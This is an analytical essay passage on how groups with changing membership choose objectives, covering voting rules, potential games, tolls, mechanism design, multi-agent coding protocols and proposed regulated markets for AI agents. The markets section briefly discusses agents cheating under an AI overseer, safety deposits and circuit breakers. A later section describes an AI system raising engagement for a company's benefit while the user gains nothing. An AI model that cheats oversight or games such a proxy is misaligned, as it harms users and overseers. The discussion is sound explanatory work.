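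In 2017 Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, which includes their moral concerns. Suppose a company can earn an extra €10 million by polluting a river, and cleaning the river would cost €30 million. Shareholders who care about the river would rather forgo the €10 million than receive it and pay for the cleaning. A shareholder who owns 0.01% of the company gives up €1,000 if the company doesn't pollute. If her vote decides the matter, she prevents €30 million of damage by giving up €1,000, so even mild concern for the river may be enough for her to vote against polluting. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such policies.

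Hart and Zingales also saw that changes of ownership can defeat this objective. A bidder who intends to pollute can offer slightly more for the shares than they are worth under the clean policy. Each small shareholder reasons that her own sale won't decide the outcome, so she takes the money. The company then belongs to somebody who doesn't care about the river, although most of the previous owners would have voted to protect it. They call this "amoral drift".

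Stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman set out in 1984, gives staff, customers, suppliers and local communities a claim on the company's decisions in their own right. Its defenders reply to Jensen that shareholders aren't the only people with something to lose. An engineer may have spent ten years learning a system that only one company uses, and a town may have built a road to the company's factory. This is a good reason to count their interests, but it doesn't settle how much weight each should get. The board also faces the boundary problem again whenever a new factory or supplier adds to the list of stakeholders. If staff also vote on hiring, they may have the same reason as Roberts's partners to keep their number small.

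### What a constitution can fix

A constitution can fix who votes, how many votes a change requires and which changes are forbidden, but it can't make later members want what the founders wanted. It fixes a procedure, though some of its clauses may also fix part of the ranking.

Such limits can make change easier as well as harder. Suppose the data centre's charter requires four fifths of the members to approve any admission after the pool and the laundry join. The residents and the council could then block the four companies, so the council can safely admit the pool and the laundry and gain 11 a year. Similarly, a rule that Roberts's club may never have fewer than 12 members would let the 13 members shrink the club to 12, because they would know it could shrink no further.

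Repealing the clause must also require more than a simple majority, because otherwise the pool, the laundry and the company would repeal it and then admit the four companies. The clause denies those three members the 4, 12 and 44 a year, respectively, that they would have gained from these admissions.

Supermajority rules cause more trouble as the members change. Suppose that, years later, the old members have been replaced by five new ones, whose ideals are 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 hours, and that any change to the hours also needs a set number of votes.

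| Votes needed to change the hours | Settings that the group can't change |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 8 |
| 4 of 5 | Anything from 2 to 9 |
| 5 of 5 | Anything from 1 to 10 |

A supermajority rule protects whatever is already in place, whether or not it suits the current members. If the group inherits 5 hours, the four-vote rule keeps it there at a total cost of 75, lower than the 90 at the majority's choice of 8. If it inherits 2 hours, the rule keeps it there too, at a total cost of 150.

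Some constitutions go further and entrench particular clauses. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or the country's division into states. The United States Constitution says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In the 1790 census, the most populous state had about 13 times as many inhabitants as the least populous. By 2020 the ratio was nearly 70, and 37 of the 50 states had joined after the founders agreed to equal votes.

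The case for entrenchment is strongest where a clause protects people whom a majority might otherwise expel or silence, since they could not vote themselves back in. It is weaker where the clause preserves a policy the founders liked. First-period dictatorship was tolerable when the people it bound had made the agreement themselves, but later members had no such chance. Holding newcomers to the existing rules is fair in a sports club, because they know the rules when they join, but much less fair for people born into a country.

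Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison answered that regular expiry would make property and government insecure, and that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit. The data centre case suggests that a clause can serve its purpose even if it later expires. With a discount factor of 0.9, the council would admit the pool and the laundry if the four-fifths rule kept the companies out for at least six years. After that, a majority of the members at that time could let the companies in.

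## Coordinating many actors without a shared objective

A constitution fixes how a group makes decisions, but many actors affect one another without ever deciding anything as a group. Drivers who share a road, for example, don't vote on who should use it. Their separate choices can still settle into a stable pattern, and sometimes that pattern minimises a function that nobody chose.

### When selfish choices minimise a function anyway

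Suppose 12 vans supply the data centre each morning, and each driver takes the quicker of two roads. On the short road, a trip takes 2 minutes for each van using it, so with 5 vans it takes 10 minutes. The long road always takes 21 minutes. If n is the number of vans and x is the number on the short road, the drivers end up minimising

P = x(x + 1) + 21(n − x).

The first part of the formula comes from adding vans to the short road one at a time and summing each van's travel time as it joins. The first takes 2 minutes, the second takes 4, and so on up to 2x for the last, for a total of x(x + 1).

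Whenever one driver switches roads, P changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. If a tenth van moves to the short road, its trip shortens from 21 minutes to 20, and P falls from 153 to 152. Every switch that saves its driver time therefore lowers P, so a series of such switches can't return to an earlier arrangement. The drivers stop when no single switch would lower P.

| Vans on the short road | P | Total travel time of all 12 vans, in minutes |
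|---|---|---|
| 5 | 177 | 197 |
| 9 | 153 | 225 |
| 10 | 152 | 242 |
| 11 | 153 | 263 |

Game theorists call a function like P a potential, and a game that has one a potential game. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that games in which actors choose between congested routes have a potential. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described the general class in 1996.

The formula stays the same when vans come or go. With 20 vans, P is still lowest when 10 take the short road and the other 10 take the long one. With 8 vans, it is lowest when all of them take the short road. P is therefore a fixed rule that takes the membership as an input.

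The potential would be a poor objective, though. Total travel time is lowest with 5 vans on the short road, but the drivers put 10 there. If they took turns, so that 5 used the short road each day, every driver would average about 16.4 minutes instead of 20 or 21. The two AI companies that shared a power line also play a potential game. Its potential is highest at the 8 hours they choose in total, although 6 would be more profitable.

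### Why most games have no potential

Suppose an inspector wants to visit the data centre during its noisiest work, and the company wants to do that work when the inspector is away. Each picks morning or afternoon and gets 1 for succeeding or 0 for failing. If both pick the morning, the company gains 1 by moving to the afternoon. The inspector then gains 1 by following, the company gains 1 by moving back, and the inspector gains 1 by following again. These four moves return both to their original choices, but a potential would have risen by 1 with each move, so this game can't have one.

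Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has a potential exactly when the gains add up to zero around every loop of this kind. Most combinations of payoffs don't meet this condition, and one unusual newcomer can break it. Suppose a lorry joins the vans, and its trip on the short road takes 3 minutes for each vehicle there instead of 2. If the lorry and then a van move onto the short road and leave it in the same order, while everyone else stays on the long road, their changes in travel time add up to −1 minute. A weighted version of P still works if each of the lorry's minutes counts as two thirds of a minute, but nobody would choose that weight on grounds of fairness.

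### The case against looking for one objective

An open system may therefore have no potential, or have one that leads its members to a bad outcome. Several researchers think it is a mistake to respond by designing a better objective.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues trace the search for one objective to an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one set of values. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on a similar assumption. Leibo and colleagues treat the axiom as optional, much as geometers can drop Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

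On one view, society resembles a patchwork quilt, in which conventions, norms and institutions stitch together patches that stay different. Members of opposing parties, for example, can pass laws together without sharing any aims, provided they follow the legislature's procedures.

As evidence, Leibo and colleagues point out that some disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. This can't refute a claim about ideal conditions, but it matters to a designer who needs an objective this year and can consult only actual people. Leibo and colleagues also largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, but their argument doesn't require them to. People could agree on how much the data centre warms the river and still disagree forever about how much the fish matter.

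In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) raise a problem that would remain even if everyone shared the same values. They call an approach to AI "solipsistic" if it treats the world as something that doesn't react to the AI system. In one scenario, competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, although every system has done its job.

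Suppose the AI company's scheduler learns from last year's data that electricity costs 2 per job at 3 a.m. and 5 during the day. It moves ten jobs to the night, for an expected saving of 30. The supplier responds to the new demand by raising the night price to 6, so the company loses 10 instead. Trivedi and colleagues call the difference, here 40, the train-test-deploy gap. They prove that optimizing harder for past patterns can lower actual performance if others react strongly enough and their reactions harm the system. Reactions don't always do harm. If other companies had responded by moving their own jobs out of the night, the company would have saved more than expected.

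Trivedi and colleagues object to building the reactions into the forecast because no past data describe a situation that has never occurred, and because people also react to forecasts. Even with a perfect forecast, the people affected would have no chance to contest the decision. These are strong reasons to distrust a plan that one actor has optimised alone. They show that a single actor will struggle to achieve a high score, but not that the outcome has no correct score.

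Carissimo and Korecki add that using a score can change what it measures. American universities used SAT exams to find the best students, but students then began to study for the test, and some cheated. Richer families paid for tutoring, so the scores partly came to reflect wealth. The people who chose the score may then no longer want to select whoever gets the highest one. Carissimo and Korecki point to evolution and economies as possible alternatives to optimisation, since both can produce desirable results without a final goal. Such processes can also settle in a bad state, as in the example of the vans.

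### Shared constraints

A constraint rules out some options and leaves the rest unranked. For example, the town could let every data centre run as it likes, provided its noise at the nearest house stays below 40 decibels. When a company builds a new centre, it has to meet the same limit. Nobody needs to know what the company wants or compute a new optimum.

But two centres that each make 40 decibels of noise at the same house make about 43 together. The town could limit the total instead, but then it would have to divide the allowance among the centres and reconsider the shares whenever a new one arrived. Constraints are also less useful when members have to make one choice together. With a cap of 6 hours on the shared data centre, the residents still ask for 0 and the company for 6.

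Leibo and colleagues propose a version for AI systems. Each system would receive information about its setting, the community using it would shape its norms, and it would keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over it. One underlying model could then serve both a technical help desk and a team of comedy writers, even though the two groups would react very differently to a mildly offensive joke. A new community would adapt the model to its own norms, while the model's provider kept basic safety limits for everyone.

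The proposal is based on argument and the history of human institutions, without new experiments. Lee and colleagues review experiments in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions without anyone imposing them. The groups also developed strong collective biases, even when the individual agents had none, so the norms that agents produce by themselves may not be good ones. Lee and colleagues think no system yet qualifies as a full society of AI agents, with individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and large scale.

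### Contracts and prices

A contract fixes particular promises between parties who may want opposite things. If the company has promised the residents no more than 4 hours a day, the promise holds even if their preferences change later. A newcomer can sign its own contract without altering theirs. But a contract usually protects only the parties to it, and no contract covers every case.

Prices can coordinate a larger and more changeable group. Suppose the town puts a toll on the short road that each driver dislikes as much as 10 extra minutes. For a sixth van, the 12-minute trip plus the toll would then be as bad as 22 minutes of driving, which is worse than the long road, so five vans use the short one. This minimises total travel time, and the same toll does so for any number of vans. If the town shares the money equally among the 12 drivers, each is better off than without the toll.

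The toll works by moving the minimum of the drivers' potential to where the town wants it. But the town had to decide what it wanted before it could calculate the toll. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) generalises this idea to networks of agents with private costs.

Suppose a planner wants 12 units of heat for the town, and its loss is the square of the shortfall. The AI company and a heating utility can each supply x units at a private cost of x². The planner announces a price of 2 × (12 − total supply), which is the rate at which extra heat would reduce its loss. Each supplier produces more while this price exceeds its marginal cost of 2x. They stop at 4 units each, when the price is 8.

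The global loss is the planner's loss plus both suppliers' costs, or 16 + 16 + 16 = 48, and no other pair of outputs gives a lower total. The planner never learned the costs. Grassi proves that the suppliers play a potential game whose potential is the negative of the global loss, and that the game's only equilibrium is the planner's optimum. If a greenhouse with the same costs joins, the price formula stays the same, each supplier produces 3 units and the price drops to 6.

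The proof has several conditions:

- The planner knows its own loss function.
- Each supplier's cost depends only on its own output.
- Outputs can vary continuously and the losses are smooth, which excludes yes-or-no choices.
- The global loss is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point and no other dips in which the agents could get stuck.
- The lowest point lies inside the permitted range of outputs, not at its edge.

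If the agents adjust at the same time, they must also take small enough steps to reach that point. For many objectives, the steps must shrink as the number of agents grows. Grassi doesn't analyse agents that manipulate the price along the way, for example by stopping early so that others adjust around them.

Open systems face a further difficulty because their members can leave. In the simplest version of the scheme, each supplier has to pay the planner's entire loss of 16 on top of its own cost of 16, so both would rather quit. The planner could add a fixed payment of 40 to each, leaving each supplier with a gain of 8, but its net payout would then be 48. Grassi accepts that the payments don't balance and leaves voluntary participation for later work. The support so far consists of proofs and numerical experiments, including some with ten million simulated agents. Grassi points out that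 the theory does not cover whether the planner's objective is good.

### Protocols for agents with different principals

Two engineers may have coding agents that edit the same files, though neither engineer can give orders to the other's agent. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, define a set of message rules for such cases. A coordinator program puts the messages in order, and the agents proceed as follows:

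1. Each agent introduces itself before it does anything else. The coordinator grants it only the roles that the session's policy allows.
2. The agent announces what it plans to do and which files or other resources it will touch.
3. If two plans overlap, the coordinator reports a conflict, and each agent can accept the report or dispute it.
4. If the agents can't settle the conflict, it goes to a named arbiter, who may be a person.
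5. If nobody rules on it in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources.

The rules also cover departures. An agent that leaves says whether its unfinished plans should lapse or pass to another agent. If it crashes, another agent can apply to take over its work. The message rules and the policy on who may settle which disputes stay fixed throughout, and the agents never have to put their objectives into a common formula.

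Qian and colleagues wrote two independent versions of the software, which exchanged messages without errors. They also ran seven demonstrations. In one, a security agent and a code-quality agent planned to change the same login files. When asked separately, both said that the security fix should go first. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the code-quality agent had little to lose by waiting.

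In another test, three agents reviewed connected parts of a program. They took 27 seconds with the protocol and 132 seconds without it, and their time waiting for one another fell from 69 seconds to 3. This was a single run, and the agents without the protocol worked one after another with human mediation. Working in parallel would have saved some of that time under any protocol. The timings also don't show whether the result served the agents' principals better.

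Freezing a disputed file also favours whoever likes it as it is, just as a supermajority rule favours the policy already in place.

### Markets for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of more limited agents that trade skills. No single agent's objective would then determine what the network does. They propose confining this trade to a controlled market that connects to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored channels.

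A newcomer would have to register an identity linked to a legally responsible owner, meet safety standards and declare a role, such as data analyst. The role would determine which tools and data the newcomer could use. Before taking on a high-stakes job, it would also put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently.

Suppose an agent could gain 50 by cheating, and the overseer catches a quarter of cheats. The stake has to exceed 200 for cheaters to lose on average. An honest newcomer who couldn't deposit that much couldn't take the job, just as a fee for each vote would have kept the council out of the data centre.

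The market would also charge agents for harm to others. If many agents search a shared database, an agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the similarity between a new entry and the existing ones, though they note that duplicates are sometimes useful. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions suddenly became much more frequent.

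The entry requirements and charging rules could stay the same as agents came and went, but the design is still a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues say that developers should first build and compare prototypes, beginning with narrow uses. They also expect that safety checks could put careful agents at a disadvantage by making them slower and more expensive. To offset this, they propose a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. This would work only if customers value safety and the certificate measures it.

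### Designing AI systems and institutions together

Market rules are of limited help if the companies behind the agents have bad goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a goal can change as it passes through a series of institutions. A person wants meaningful contact with friends. A social media platform measures this as engagement, its owners count daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. An AI system that raised engagement would serve the company's aims even if the user had no meaningful contact with friends.

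Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to share "thick" models of value, which record why people want things as well as what they choose. An ordinary preference ranking can't distinguish someone who puts work before family out of ambition from someone who does so under pressure. A thick model would include the reason, so a system could treat the two cases differently. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which constrains sentences without determining what people say. The grammar would stay fixed while newcomers added their own values and reasons.

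Deciding what the grammar allows is difficult. If it excludes addictions and passing fads, someone has to judge whether a resident's sudden enthusiasm for silence is a value or a fad, and the resident may not accept that judgment. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

Trivedi and colleagues also want researchers to treat institutions as something to design. They would test an AI system among people and other systems that adapt to it, because a fixed test can't reveal how others will respond. They find that no current evaluation method meets all their requirements, which include an explicit choice of the equilibrium the test should measure.

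### What a group loses without an objective

A group that has no objective may not notice that it is failing. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) argues that AI research should follow shared global goals, and gives the example of self-driving cars. Once manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure are included, autonomous electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric ones. Somebody who measured only individual cars would miss this and report a success, because autonomy cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, according to one estimate the paper cites.

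This example supports measuring the whole system, which requires less than setting a global objective. A town can track emissions, noise and travel time without combining them into one number. It needs to combine them only when a choice would improve some and worsen others. Pérez-Ortiz herself writes that problems such as climate change have no well-defined global optimum.

Critics of a single objective also need a standard of their own. Trivedi and colleagues use a welfare function W to define the risk that a new AI system will tip a society into a worse equilibrium. They take the difference in W between the old equilibrium and the new one, and write in their appendix that "equilibrium welfare is the relevant objective". They suggest that W could be the sum of everyone's welfare or the welfare of the worst-off member. Suppose one equilibrium gives two members 9 and 1, and another gives them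 4 each. Moving from the first to the second lowers the sum from 10 to 8 but raises the minimum from 1 to 4. Whether the new system did harm therefore depends on the choice of W, which brings back the dispute over weights.

A group without an objective can also get stuck in an outcome that all its members dislike, as the van drivers do every morning. Leibo and colleagues observe that coercion and the inertia of established practice can hold a society's rules in place, so a norm's stability is weak evidence that anybody likes it. The Pareto principle is enough to detect this kind of failure without weighting the drivers' interests, since every driver would prefer to take turns.

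With these substitutes, a group is still subject to goals that somebody else has set. Tomašev and colleagues would reward agents for meeting predefined safety objectives. In MPAC, whoever writes the session policy decides who can be an arbiter. Leibo and colleagues want above all to prevent conflicts from spiralling out of control, which is also a goal, though people with very different values can share it. A noise limit of 40 decibels trades sleep against computing just as a weight in an objective function does, but it can be harder to see who chose the tradeoff.

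Trivedi and colleagues argue that a single optimiser still has to operate among people, institutions and other algorithms, so it faces interactions too, without having prepared for them. This is a fair answer to the claim that many interacting systems fail in worse ways than one well-designed optimiser, and a reason to design the rules carefully. But designers still need a way to tell better rules from worse ones, which Carissimo and Korecki, like Kloumann and Tygert, would leave to human judgment.

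### Whether everything maximises something

A defender of global objectives might reply that a group always has one, even if it is unstated, because any consistent pattern of choice maximises some function. A simple theorem supports this. Suppose a group can compare every pair of options on a finite list, and its comparisons never form a cycle. If each option's score is the number of others it beats, the group always chooses the option with the highest score.

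Some groups don't meet these conditions. No scores fit the majority votes on the fans, the pipe and the power line, because the votes form a cycle and each option would have to score higher than itself. An open group's preference can also reverse when its membership changes. The data centre's members preferred 4 hours to 1 while the company belonged, and the reverse after it left.

One can defend the reply by treating "4 hours with the company" and "4 hours without it" as different options. The two choices are then consistent, but only because the group no longer faces the same pair of options twice. With options described this finely, a function that gives 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else would fit any history. Carissimo and Korecki similarly argue that an individual's action can be optimal by some standard without resulting from optimisation, and that an observer can judge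 it optimal only afterwards, by comparing it with an outside objective.

Even when the choices are consistent, they rarely determine the function. Suppose an observer sees the original three members rank 4 hours above 1 and 1 above 8. These choices fit a preference for options close to 4 hours, but they also fit a preference for options close to 3. If the group must then choose between 2 and 5 hours, the first function ranks 5 higher and the second ranks 2 higher, and the observer can't tell from the record which is right. The record is even less useful once a new member arrives, because it contains no choices by a group that included the newcomer.

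The potential in the van example is more informative than this because it comes from the travel times on the two roads rather than from a record of past trips. It predicts where a thirteenth van will go. But predicting drivers' choices doesn't make P a good objective. A town that adopted it would send ten vans down the short road, and the drivers would spend longer travelling than if they took turns.
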